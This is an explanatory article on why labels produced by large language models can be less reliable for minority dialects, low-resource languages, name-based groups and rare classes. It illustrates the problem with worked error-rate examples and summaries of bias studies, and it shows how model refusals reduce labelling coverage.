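# When labels written by large language models are less reliable for minority groups and rare classes

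## How LLM labels are made and what unequal reliability means

Data labelling, or annotation, means assigning each item in a dataset to a category. For example, a labeller might mark a social media post as "hateful" or "harmless", assign a news story to a topic, or give a student's essay a score. People used to do this by hand, but large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do a growing share because they can follow written instructions and cost far less per item. Smaller models are then trained on the labels, and researchers calculate statistics from them. LLM labels are often about as good as human ones on average, but the average can mislead because errors may be concentrated in one dialect, language or rarely used category while the rest of the dataset has almost none.

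Labelling by LLM is still new in published social science. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) reviewed 2,143 papers published in eight flagship journals between 2022 and late 2025. In 27 of them, little more than 1%, researchers prompted an LLM to measure a social concept, and in 25 of those the task was to annotate or code data. The measurements usually fed the main analysis, however, and journals lag behind current research practice. *Generative AI in Sociological Research* (Alvero, Stoltz and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 433 authors from sociology journals in the first half of 2025. About 22% of those who use computational methods, and 14% of the rest, used generative AI in analysis tasks, a category wider than labelling. Objections on principle are rare. Only 8 of the 93 papers reviewed in *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) argued against automated annotation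 by LLM.

### From unlabelled items to a result

A researcher starts with unlabelled items, such as posts, and writes a prompt, the instruction that goes to the LLM with each item. The prompt names the categories and ideally defines them, but often the definitions are missing. Desai and colleagues counted 50 measurement tasks in their 27 papers, and in 29 of these the researchers gave the concept only as a word or short phrase. One prompt asked for a 1 if a post was offensive and a 0 if not, without defining "offensive". The model then applies whatever sense of the word it acquired in training, which may not suit every group of writers equally well.

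The LLM that assigns the labels is the annotator model. For each item, it calculates the probability of every possible next word or word fragment and uses these probabilities to continue the text. A label is therefore a likely continuation of the prompt, but it may be wrong, as Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) point out in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*. Software then turns the reply into a category. Some items get no usable label because the model declines to answer or a content filter blocks the text. Labelling coverage is the share of items for which the annotator model returns a usable label.

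The labels can then be used to train a student model, usually a much smaller classifier that can handle new items quickly. Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) explain in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* that online platforms do this because running a large model on every post is often too slow and too expensive. Their survey describes a media-bias project in which three LLMs voted on each item and produced 48,330 labels. Classifiers trained only on those labels performed nearly as well as classifiers trained on expert labels, or better, so the method can work well. Researchers can also use the labels without training a student model, by counting them or entering them in a regression to estimate, for example, the share of hateful posts in each community.

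### Human reference labels

Researchers check an LLM's label against a human reference label, which comes from human judges or from a person's own report. Many papers call this reference "gold" or "ground truth", which overstates its reliability. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took one yes-or-no labelling task from each of 14 political science studies and drew 100 texts per study. Thirteen LLMs, three doctoral students and a pool of 165 crowd workers labelled the texts from identical instructions. Apart from one older, weaker model, the LLMs agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another, and the LLMs disagreed most on the texts that the students also disagreed on. So when an LLM's label differs from the reference label, the LLM may be wrong, the human may be wrong, or the text and the coding rule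 may allow both readings.

Human judges and an LLM can agree perfectly and both be wrong if they misread a dialect in the same way. A reference label for a post in a dialect is weak if none of the judges speak that dialect, but readers often can't find out who the judges were. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 human annotation tasks from 1,603 papers in natural language processing, the field that studies language by computer. The papers often omitted the annotators' training, language proficiency and social background.

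Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, try to estimate how much of the disagreement comes from the task. They give two new human annotators the same instructions as the LLM and compare both with the reference. They attribute a fraction *h*/(*h* + *m*) of the model's errors to the task, where *h* is the share of items the humans get wrong and *m* is the share the model gets wrong. If *h* is 10% and *m* is 20%, that fraction is a third. They calculate it separately for near misses on an ordered scale and for gross errors. The rule is more a convention than a measurement, since it still attributes half of a model's errors to the model when the model is exactly as accurate as the humans, but it avoids attributing every mismatch to the LLM.

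### The basic error measures

Researchers compare the reference labels with the LLM's labels in a confusion matrix, a table that counts the items with each combination of the two. With two categories, the table has four cells. "Positive" means the category of interest, here "hateful".

| | LLM label: hateful | LLM label: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Reference label: hateful | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
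| Reference label: harmless | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

Four ratios come out of it:

- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / all items, the share of labels that match the reference.
- True positive rate = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real positives that the LLM marks positive.
- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of real negatives that the LLM marks positive.
- Label precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of items with a positive label that really are positive.

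Label precision behaves differently from the two rates above it, because it also depends on how common the positives are. If a share π of the items is really positive, then

label precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Take a labeller with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 4%. When half the items are positive, its label precision is 96%. When one item in ten is positive, the figure drops to 71%, and at one in a hundred it is 19%. The labeller has not changed at all. There are simply so many negatives that even a small percentage of them swamps the real positives. This is the ordinary trouble with a rare class, meaning a category that few items in the dataset belong to.

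### The 10,000-post example

An invented dataset of 10,000 posts illustrates unequal error. Members of group A wrote 9,000 of the posts, and members of group B wrote 1,000. In each group, 10% of the posts are hateful, and the reference labels are correct. The LLM correctly flags 90% of the hateful posts in each group, but it also wrongly flags 4% of group A's harmless posts and 20% of group B's.

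| | Group A | Group B | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Really hateful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Hateful, with the label "hateful" | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Harmless, with the label "hateful" | 324 | 180 | 504 |
| True positive rate | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 4% | 20% | 5.6% |
| Accuracy | 95.4% | 81.0% | 94.0% |
| Share with the label "hateful" | 12.6% | 27.0% | 14.0% |
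| Label precision | 71% | 33% | 64% |

A researcher who computes only overall accuracy gets 94.0% and will probably be satisfied with the labels. That figure is close to group A's 95.4% because A supplies 90% of the posts, so B's 81.0% lowers it only slightly. Even if the LLM flagged half of B's harmless posts, overall accuracy would still be 91.3%, and the errors could go unnoticed.

Group B's 81.0% accuracy is also worse than it sounds, because a labeller that called every post harmless would score 90% there without finding any hate. For this reason, Fang and colleagues advise against relying on accuracy when categories are rare. They recommend reporting precision and the true positive rate (often called recall) for each class.

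The errors distort the estimated share of hateful posts. In both groups, 10% of posts are hateful, but the LLM labels 12.6% of A's posts and 27.0% of B's as hateful, so B appears more than twice as hateful as A. The gap comes entirely from false flags. The LLM correctly flags 9% of each group's posts, but it also wrongly flags 3.6% of A's posts and 18% of B's. The errors also matter to anyone who acts on individual labels, because two in three of B's posts labeled "hateful" are harmless.

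### How errors can be spread

Machine-learning researchers call wrong labels in a dataset "label noise" and classify it by what the chance of an error depends on. In the simplest kind, called uniform or symmetric noise, every item is equally likely to be mislabeled, and a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other categories. Experimenters like this kind because they can produce it by flipping labels at random.

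When error is class-dependent, the chance of a wrong label depends only on the item's true category. A labeller might miss a tenth of hateful posts and flag a twentieth of harmless ones, regardless of who wrote them or how they are worded. Formally, P(*ỹ* | *x*, *y*) = P(*ỹ* | *y*), where *y* is the true category, *ỹ* is the label and *x* is the item's own features. *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (2025) adopts this condition for all the errors it studies, including uniform ones.

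LLMs favor some classes over others when labeling. Kath and colleagues report that the older models Flan-T5 and OPT-IML gave the label "abusive" too seldom, while LLaMA-2-Chat and GPT-3.5 gave it too often, and these tendencies held across several datasets and prompts. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares the confusion matrix of Llama-3-70b's labels on SemEval, a dataset of relations between words, with that of artificial noise at a similar rate. About half the labels were wrong in each case. The artificial noise affected every class about equally, whereas the LLM's accuracy varied considerably between classes and its mistakes followed real relationships between them. The error rate comes from a hard task and a 2024 model, so it is weak evidence about current systems. The uneven pattern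 is the more useful finding, because a method that copes with random errors may not cope with errors that follow such a pattern.

Label error is group-dependent when its rate differs between groups. In the 10,000-post example, the rates differ even among posts of the same true category. A harmless post by a member of B is five times as likely to be mislabeled as a harmless post by a member of A. The error rate for hateful posts is the same in both groups, so checking only the true positive rate would miss the problem.

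Error may also depend on the individual item. Sarcasm, a quoted slur or an ambiguous sentence is harder to label than a direct insult, and the texts that divided both students and LLMs in the study by Nakamura and colleagues are of this sort. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) treats item-dependent noise as the more realistic model of annotation mistakes, and *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) used an LLM to generate such noise for experiments. Differences in error between groups will often result from item-dependent error. An annotator model usually has only the text, not the writer's identity, so if B's harmless posts attract more false flags, the cause must be their wording or subject. The false flags will then fall mostly on people who write like members of B, whichever group they belong to.

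Each of these patterns can vary for the same LLM, depending on the dataset and the prompt. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) examined LLM labelling of the names of people, places and other entities in text. On one dataset, most errors were missed names, while on another the mix of errors changed substantially with the prompt. The errors found in one project are therefore poor evidence of which errors to expect in the next.

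Whether errors cancel out also matters. Fang and colleagues had an LLM score ten conversations from 0 to 2 for how specific a student's study goal was. Seven scores differed from the expert's, all by being exactly one point too high. This is systematic error, which more data would not remove. Random error goes in both directions. In their simulated regression, where the true slope was 0.50, random error in the predictor reduced the estimated slope to 0.29, whereas a constant upward shift left it at 0.49. The shift barely changes the slope only because it is the same for every observation. If only one group's scores had shifted, the labels would have shown a false difference between groups, as they do between A and B.

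### Rare classes and minority groups

A rare class is defined by what the items are, whereas a minority group is a social or language group that produced a small share of the data. The two are easy to confuse. In the example, hateful posts are a rare class, but members of group A wrote 900 of the 1,000 such posts. Group B is a minority group, but 900 of its 1,000 posts belong to the common class, "harmless". B is harmed when those harmless posts are falsely flagged, and a remedy aimed at the rare class, such as collecting more examples of hate, might not reduce the false flags.

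Minority groups and rare classes sometimes overlap. If the task is to sort posts by language, a minority language is itself a rare class. In American medical records, sickle cell disease is a rare diagnosis and most patients who have it are Black, so a labeller that misses the diagnosis mainly mislabels the records of Black patients.

Very few posts may belong to both a minority group and a rare class. In the example, hateful posts by members of B make up 100 of the 10,000, or 1%. Desai and colleagues found validation samples as small as 50 posts out of 68,000. A random sample of 50 from the example would contain about five posts by members of B, and there is about a 60% chance that none of them would be hateful.

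## Labels that change with dialect, names and language

In the 10,000-post example, the LLM flags group B's harmless posts five times as often as group A's, but the table doesn't show why. Members of B may write about more sensitive subjects or quote insults more often. Researchers can rule out such causes by holding a text's content fixed, changing only a clue to who wrote it, and checking whether the label changes. The clue is usually a name or a dialect. Most of this work compares Standard American English (SAE) with African American English (AAE), which has its own grammatical rules and, according to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), more than 30 million speakers.

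### The same text with another name or dialect

The most direct test of labelling is Törnberg's *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026). Between January and March 2026, Törnberg collected about 4 million yes-or-no judgements from 19 LLMs, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.

In the first experiment, Törnberg wrote 211 short self-introductions with a slot for a first name. He gave each model the same text twice, once with a White name and once with an Arab, Asian, Black or Hispanic name of the same gender, and asked one of 39 yes-or-no questions about the person, such as whether they were intelligent, lazy or hireable. The gap is the share of "yes" answers with the minority name minus the share with the White name, so a gap of −0.060 means the "yes" share was six percentage points lower with the minority name.

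The second experiment changed dialect, using 35 matched pairs of texts. Of these, 15 were introductions and 20 were messages expressing confrontation or frustration. Törnberg turned the SAE versions into AAE by applying nine documented features, such as "ain't", double negatives and the dropping of "is" or "are". The models answered 14 questions about the introductions and judged the messages for toxicity and anger. They produced 144,402 usable labels out of a planned 152,000 (the next section covers refusals).

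The table compares the dialect gaps with the gaps for Black names. "Leaned" counts the models whose gap had the same sign as the average, and "significant" counts those whose gap was too large to attribute to chance.

| Question | Dialect gap (AAE minus SAE) | Leaned / significant, of 19 | Name gap (Black minus White) | Leaned / significant, of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −0.774 | 19 / 19 | −0.009 | 15 / 1 |
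| Educated speaker | −0.688 | 19 / 19 | −0.020 | 15 / 1 |
| Hireable | −0.305 | 19 / 14 | +0.031 | 19 / 0 |
| Self-disciplined | −0.148 | 16 / 9 | −0.060 | 18 / 7 |
| Angry message | +0.153 | 19 / 9 | not tested | |
| Toxic message | +0.091 | 18 / not reported | not tested | |

The name results look stronger than they are because so many models leaned the same way. For example, 18 of the 19 models rated people with Black names as more aggressive, but the average gap was 1.2 percentage points and only one model's gap was significant. The models' agreement is also not independent evidence. They were given the same introductions with the same names and were trained on overlapping web text, so a quirk in that shared material could shift all their ratings in the same direction.

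Törnberg ran 2,964 name tests, one for each combination of model, question and group. About 150 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if names made no difference, so Törnberg applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false alarms to a small share of the results that pass. After correction, 116 name gaps (4%) were significant, compared with 121 of 304 dialect gaps (40%). The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because Törnberg corrected the dialect tests separately for each model, but the gaps were also larger for dialect than for names.

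A name gap that is not statistically significant may still be real. Each test used roughly 750 pairs. If a model's two labels differed in a tenth of those pairs, the standard error would be about 1.2 points, and the test would usually miss a true gap of one or two points. The choice of names may also have shrunk the measured gaps. Törnberg picked them with a text-embedding model, which scores how closely a name is associated with a group, and his list of Arab men's names includes Rajesh, which is Indian, and Alain, which is French.

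The dialect gaps are far too large to raise such doubts, but they come from only 35 pairs of texts. Running each text through a model many times makes the label for that text more certain but doesn't add new texts. The models also received AAE and SAE texts mixed together in batches of ten, which may have sharpened the contrast between them. A writer working from a list of dialect features can also put more of them into a sentence than speakers do. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) object that most evaluations of this kind use synthetic, stylized or decontextualized text. They took their own test passages from authentic conversations.

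The gaps also vary widely between models, from −0.145 to −0.988 on professional tone. Llama 4 Maverick was the most extreme case overall, with significant gaps on 15 of the 16 questions. It labeled 94% of the SAE introductions professional in tone and none of the AAE ones. It also answered that the writer had probably been to prison for 22% of the AAE introductions and none of the SAE ones.

Hireability is the odd case, because all 19 models favoured Arab names over White ones, by 7.6 points on average, and the gap was significant in 12 of them. All 19 also leaned towards Black names, though the gap was not significant in any single model. In experiments with fictitious applications, human employers have tended to do the opposite, giving minority names fewer callbacks. But when the clue was dialect rather than a name, the models rated AAE writers as much less hireable. Törnberg suggests that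 developers trained the models hard against name-based hiring bias, which is easy to audit and embarrassing when found, but did not do the same for dialect. The experiment did not test this explanation. An auditor who swapped names and asked only about hiring would conclude that the model treats minorities well.

### Which gaps are labelling errors

A label can only be wrong if the question has a right answer, and toxicity is the clearest case among Törnberg's questions. Two messages that make the same complaint in the same terms should get the same toxicity label, so if the labels differ, at least one is wrong. The comparison can't show which, because the model might over-flag AAE or miss toxicity in SAE. No rewording is perfectly neutral either. Some readers may hear a double negative as more forceful, for example. Judges who speak AAE could settle both points by rating the pairs, but Törnberg's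 experiment has no human labels.

The labels for "professional tone" are harder to judge. AAE is fully rule-governed, so Törnberg argues that the penalty has no linguistic basis. But "professional" is a social judgement, and many people don't regard low-prestige dialects as professional. A researcher predicting how prejudiced managers will react to a cover letter may need labels that reproduce the prejudice, but the same labels would be badly wrong for a study of whether employees write courteously to customers. The gap of −0.774 is therefore strong evidence that dialect changes the label and weaker evidence that the label is mistaken. The gap becomes an error once the researcher has defined the concept in a way that excludes dialect, which Desai and colleagues found researchers often fail to do.

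The text doesn't contain the answers to many of the name questions. One introduction continues after the name: "I enjoy quiet moments at home. Routine suits me fine." Nobody could tell from this whether the writer is intelligent, and a model that must reply yes or no will use whatever else it has, including the name. For some questions, using the name might improve its guesses. The prompt asked whether a statement was more likely true than not, and poverty rates differ between ethnic groups in the United States. Models rated people with Hispanic names as more likely to be poor, and this 2.2-point gap need not be a statistical mistake. It would still ruin a study of how poverty relates to ethnicity, because the labels would already contain the relationship the researcher hoped to measure.

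The toxicity gap is smaller than the others but would still matter in practice. Suppose the LLM in the 10,000-post example wrongly flagged 13.1% of B's harmless posts, which is A's 4% plus Törnberg's 9.1 points. It would falsely flag 118 of B's 900 harmless posts and correctly flag 90 hateful ones. The estimated share of hateful posts would be 20.8% for B against 12.6% for A, and more than half of B's flagged posts would be harmless. The real gap in false flags could be larger or smaller, because Törnberg's messages were all confrontational and the experiment compared rates of "yes" answers rather than error rates.

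### Other dialects, and whether the cause is "bad spelling"

Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) tested whether LLMs simply mark down text that looks full of mistakes in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*. They took 350 Wikipedia passages in seven German dialects, paired each with a standard German version that a native speaker had checked, and showed both to ten models as the work of "Writer A" and "Writer B". The models then assigned adjectives such as "scholarly" or "illiterate" to one writer or the other. A score of 1 means that the dialect writer always got the adjectives that fit the stereotype, and 0 means no pattern. GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 for "uneducated".

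For the spelling test, Bui and colleagues replaced the dialect passage with standard German and corrupted about half the words, by changing letters or by deleting, swapping and inserting whole words. On every trait but friendliness, the models showed more bias against real dialect than against the corrupted text. Errors alone therefore can't explain the result, although random typos only roughly imitate what a reader unfamiliar with Bavarian would see. The forced choice between two writers also exaggerates the size of the bias, because a model with a slight but consistent preference would score 1. The scores therefore can't be read as error rates in ordinary labelling.

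Within the same model family, larger versions were usually more biased than smaller ones, so moving to a larger model is not an obvious fix. When the models had to make decisions about the writers, such as who should apply for which job, the larger version was more biased in all 22 of the significant comparisons that used dialect text. Telling a model outright that a writer used a dialect also usually produced more bias than showing it the dialect. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers have corrected the biases that are easy to see, unless they looked only for bias about race and sex, as Bui and colleagues suspect.

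A variety's social standing seems to matter as well as its speakers' race. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) compared housing-related judgements across SAE, AAE, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, and found both kinds of bias. In *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024) had three LLMs rate toxicity in 60 language varieties. The models' ratings were sensitive to dialect, but they were even less consistent with human ratings than they were across dialects.

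### Languages with little training data

Dialect bias can arise even when a model understands the text, but for many languages the more basic worry is that it doesn't understand the text. Researchers call a language "low-resource" if it has little digital text and few labelled datasets, which is true of most of Africa's roughly 2,000 languages.

*African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) compares English with 14 African languages on seven tasks. The report dates from October 2026, but it covers older models and takes many of its scores from earlier papers. Three of the tasks resemble annotation: recognising what a user wants (intent), assigning a topic, and judging whether one sentence follows from another (inference). Each cell gives the percentage score for English, then the average for the African languages.

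| Model | Intent | Topic | Inference | All seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (27B) | 84.0 / 31.4 | 89.3 / 66.6 | 67.8 / 43.7 | 80.6 / 43.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87.6 / 82.5 | 86.8 / 84.9 | 87.0 / 66.5 | 79.7 / 66.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 87.8 / 84.4 | 89.7 / 84.8 | 88.5 / 67.5 | 81.0 / 67.0 |

GPT-4.1's overall gap of 14 points is a poor guide to any one labelling job, because the gap varies by task. On intent and topic it is between three and five points, so a researcher sorting Swahili news by subject may have little to worry about. On inference, which depends on exactly what a sentence implies, it is 21 points. The choice of annotator model also matters. Gemma 2, a small open model, labels topics as well as GPT-4.1 in English but far worse in African languages. Results also differ among the African languages. Gemini 2.0 assigned topics in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic about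 as well as in English, and did worst in Wolof, Luganda and Oromo.

Comparisons between languages are most informative when the model gets the same questions in each, because otherwise one language may have a harder test. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) used the same questions in 15 languages, asking LLMs to pick the better of two answers. They were most accurate in European languages, less accurate in Asian ones and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba. The ranking of the models hardly changed between languages, so a model that does well in English is a reasonable first choice for other languages, but its English accuracy doesn't indicate how accurate it will be in them.

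Results for newer models are patchy and mixed. On *IndicParam* (2025), a benchmark for Indian languages, GPT-5 scored 45.1% and Gemini 2.5 scored 59.2% across languages with extremely little data. GPT-5 did no better on four Indian languages with somewhat more data, so scarcity can't be the only cause of its errors. Results are better in hate-speech detection. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) tested Southeast Asian languages using the F1 score, which combines label precision and the true positive rate and is high only when both are. OpenAI's o3 scored 89 in Indonesian and 88 in Vietnamese.

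*Universal NER v2* (2026) gave GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite the same guidelines as human annotators for marking the names of people, places and organisations. Agreement with the humans was strong on a Greek dataset and low on a Czech one, which doesn't fit a simple divide between large and small languages. GPT-5 Mini also disagreed with the humans in English, marking 1,262 names in a set of texts where they had marked 682.

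GPT-5.2 is the most recent model to be compared directly with human raters in African languages. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) had GPT-5.2 and native speakers score the same 100 samples of language-teaching material in ten languages. The native speakers mostly gave higher scores, especially for linguistic accuracy and teaching quality, and the gap was wider in Yoruba and Zulu than in Amharic, Somali or Oromo. In Yoruba, either the model's scores were too low or the speakers' scores were too high. Developers have only recently begun to publish figures of this kind themselves. Anthropic first reported the accuracy gap between English and low-resource languages in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

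### What the Bangla study tested

*Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) measures how often LLMs change a label when the prompt assigns them a different annotator identity. Hasan and colleagues gave 17 LLMs 5,000 Bangla comments from social media, half of them hateful, and asked for one of six labels for each comment. The prompt told the model that it was, for instance, a female annotator and then, with the same comment, a male one. Three graduate students had supplied the reference labels by majority vote. The experiment had no English comparison, so it doesn't show whether LLMs label Bangla worse than English.

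How often the labels changed depended heavily on the model. Qwen 2.5, with only 7 billion parameters, changed 0.86% of its labels between the personas "female" and "not female". GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 31.45% between "journalist" and "not journalist". This instability is a reason to avoid giving annotator models a persona, but it isn't group-dependent label error as the first section defines it, because the writers of the comments stayed the same throughout.

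Stable labels can also be inaccurate. Qwen's F1 score was only a little above 41%, and GPT-4o Mini's was 42.4% in the role of a politician. The labels were part of the difficulty because "offensive", "harmful" and other kinds of hate overlap, and scores rose when Hasan and colleagues cut the number of categories. The absolute scores also need caution because the paper reports an F1 of about 44% for a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in the main test but more than 75% in a separate test of prompt wording on comments about gender. Most of the 17 models are also old by now.

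A comparison between languages gives better evidence that Bangla itself causes difficulty. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) lists an evaluation in which humans and LLMs scored answers directly. Their agreement averaged 0.31 on Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and was markedly lower for Bengali, another name for Bangla, and for Odia. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) summarises a separate evaluation of five LLM judges in 25 languages. Kappa averaged about 0.3 and was lower in low-resource languages, even for judges with multilingual training.

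Low agreement between an LLM and human annotators may be partly due to unreliable human labels. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found that people marking translation errors also agreed poorly with one another when the language pair was low-resource. For some pairs, the LLM agreed with the humans more than they agreed among themselves. When human labels are this unreliable, agreement with them doesn't show how good the LLM's labels are. Good reference labels are often hardest to get for the languages in which an LLM most needs checking.

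### Why models read some varieties worse

The simplest explanation is that models see less text in some languages and dialects during training. Azime and colleagues calculate that African languages make up less than 0.5% of the documents in FineWeb2, a large collection of non-English web text used to train language models. Across their 14 languages, GPT-4o tended to do better relative to English in those with more text in FineWeb2. The rank correlation was 0.85 for topic labels and 0.64 for translation, though 14 languages are too few to estimate either figure precisely. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites estimates that AAE makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major training collections. *Fairness or Fluency?* concludes that closeness to English probably matters too, since the amount of training text did not fully explain which languages its models judged well.

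Another possible cause is the way models split text. An LLM reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it has fewer whole-word tokens for languages that were rare in the text used to build its vocabulary. *The African Language Tax* (2026) measured how many tokens different models need for the same content. With GPT-4o's vocabulary, Amharic takes 7.4 times as many as English, and French takes 1.2 times as many. Fragments carry less meaning than words, so this could hurt labelling. But Swahili and Wolof both need about 1.5 times as many tokens as English, and GPT-4o does best in Swahili and very badly in Wolof. The amount of training text better explains the difference between those two languages.

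Neither explanation fully covers AAE, because its vocabulary and spelling largely overlap with those of SAE. For AAE, it may matter more which kinds of text the model treats as likely. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* found that six open-weight models were more likely to continue a passage in SAE than in AAE, even when everything before it was in AAE. Grammar triggered this more than vocabulary did, and double negatives, such as "ain't nobody", triggered it most. The test measured continuations rather than labels, but an LLM also produces a label by continuing its prompt, so a tendency to treat AAE as unlikely text may well affect its labels too.

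Some of the difficulty may come from applying a concept outside English. *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026) cites work on three low-resource South Asian languages, which found that translating posts into English before classifying them gave better results than prompting in the original language. Translation can only lose information, so the improvement suggests that the models applied the category better in English than in the language of the post.

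Finally, LLMs learn from human judgements, which are themselves biased. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews older research on hate-speech datasets labelled by people. In widely used datasets, features of AAE correlated with toxicity labels, and models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet "offensive" if it was in AAE. Human annotators applied that label significantly less often when they knew a tweet's likely dialect. In later work, annotators who held more racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic. LLMs may pick up the same bias when developers train them on people's ratings of answers. Research cited in *Dialect vs Demographics* found that the reward models that stand in for human raters during training are about 4% less accurate on AAE.

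### Agreement with different groups of readers

In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) found little sign that LLM labels side with the majority of human readers against minorities, as they might be expected to if human judgements are the source. They used four English datasets of comments or emails that people had rated for toxicity, offensiveness or politeness. All four recorded the raters' gender and education, and three also recorded their race. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash labelled the same texts with three prompts each. The researchers then compared each LLM label with each rater's and estimated how the chance of agreement depended on the rater's demographics.

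The probability that a model agreed with any one demographic group stayed between 0.46 and 0.55, and the favoured group changed with the dataset. The models agreed slightly more with white raters on offensiveness and politeness, and with non-white raters on one of the toxicity datasets. Within a dataset, the three models mostly favoured the same group, which suggests that the differences came from the task or the pool of raters rather than from a fixed preference in the LLMs. How much the human raters disagreed with one another about a text was by far the best predictor of the models' agreement with them. Brown and colleagues conclude that researchers who label data with LLMs need not worry much about under-representing particular groups. However, their race variable had only two values, white and non-white, and the offensiveness data had just 65 non-white raters.

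This doesn't contradict Törnberg, because Brown and colleagues measured whether an LLM's labels match the opinions of particular groups of readers, while Törnberg changed the apparent writer or subject of a text and used no readers. An LLM can agree equally well with Black and white readers across a whole dataset and still over-flag posts in AAE, either because both groups of readers misjudge those posts too or because there are too few of them to affect the average.

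In the 10,000-post example, comparing the LLM's agreement with each group's readers would reveal little. Suppose that readers from both groups label every post. B's readers always match the reference labels. A's readers do too, except that they label as hate the same 180 harmless posts by members of B that the LLM wrongly flags. The LLM then agrees with A's readers on 95.8% of posts and with B's readers on 94.0%. A researcher would probably dismiss a difference of less than two points, even though the LLM mislabelled a fifth of the harmless posts by members of B.

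## When the model declines to label some people

An annotator model sometimes returns no usable label. Researchers usually drop those items and analyse the rest, which does little harm if the model skips items at random. If it skips some kinds of people or posts more than others, the remaining data are biased even when every label is right.

Suppose the LLM in the 10,000-post example declines to label half of group B's harmless posts because they quote slurs, but labels every other post correctly. Of its 9,550 labels, 550 are for group B's posts, and 100 of those posts are hateful. The estimated share of hateful posts in group B is therefore 18.2% instead of 10%, almost twice group A's estimate, which stays at 10%.

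Accuracy figures can hide this because researchers often calculate them only on the items that received a label. Labelling coverage shows how many items that leaves out, and it links two kinds of accuracy:

- Accuracy among labelled items = correct labels / labelled items.
- Total accuracy = correct labels / all items.

Total accuracy is coverage multiplied by accuracy among labelled items. For example, a model that labels half the items and gets 90% of those right has a total accuracy of 45%.

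### Inferring race and gender from names

Researchers who study unequal treatment in hiring or citation often have only people's names, so they use software to infer race or gender. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, compared three LLMs with seven older tools on this task. The LLMs received a name and a country code, and the prompt allowed them to answer "Unknown". Pipal and colleagues counted a label as missing if the model answered "Unknown", refused to answer, or named a category they could not use.

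One test used 10,000 Chinese given names in Pinyin, the Latin-letter spelling, in which men and women share many names. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled only 8.2% of them and chose the majority gender for 85.1% of those. Genderize.io, a service based on first-name frequencies, labelled 79.3% and chose the majority gender for 70.4% of those. On the 735 names that both labelled, they did equally well. Gemini 2.5 Flash still did better than Genderize.io on the names both labelled, 87.7% to 80.9%, but it labelled only 28.4% of the full set.

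Another test used 300 authors cited in political science journals, whose race a research assistant had coded from public profiles. Haiku matched the assistant on 89.5% of the authors it labelled, compared with 80.3% for WRU, a tool that used only Census surname data in this test. But the sample had a larger share of hard cases than the full set of cited authors. Weighting the results to represent that full set gave 94.3% for Haiku and 94.6% for WRU.

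The largest test of race labels used 19,998 North Carolina voters. The human reference label was each voter's self-reported race in the state's voter file. The table covers the 17,998 voters who reported being White, Black, Hispanic or Asian, the four categories the tools could return. Pyethnicity is a small neural network trained on voter files. WRU, in this test, combined surnames with the racial make-up of each voter's neighbourhood.

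| Tool | Labelling coverage | Accuracy among labelled | Total accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyethnicity | 100.0% | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| WRU | 99.6% | 74.1% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.7% | 78.6% | 71.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 95.6% | 73.5% | 70.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.5% | 89.3% | 45.1% |

Haiku appears to be the most accurate tool because of which voters it labelled. On those same 9,088 voters, pyethnicity was right 90.0% of the time. Pyethnicity also gives a probability for each label, so Pipal and colleagues could exclude its hard cases too. On the half of the voters whose labels had the highest probabilities, it was right 94.1% of the time.

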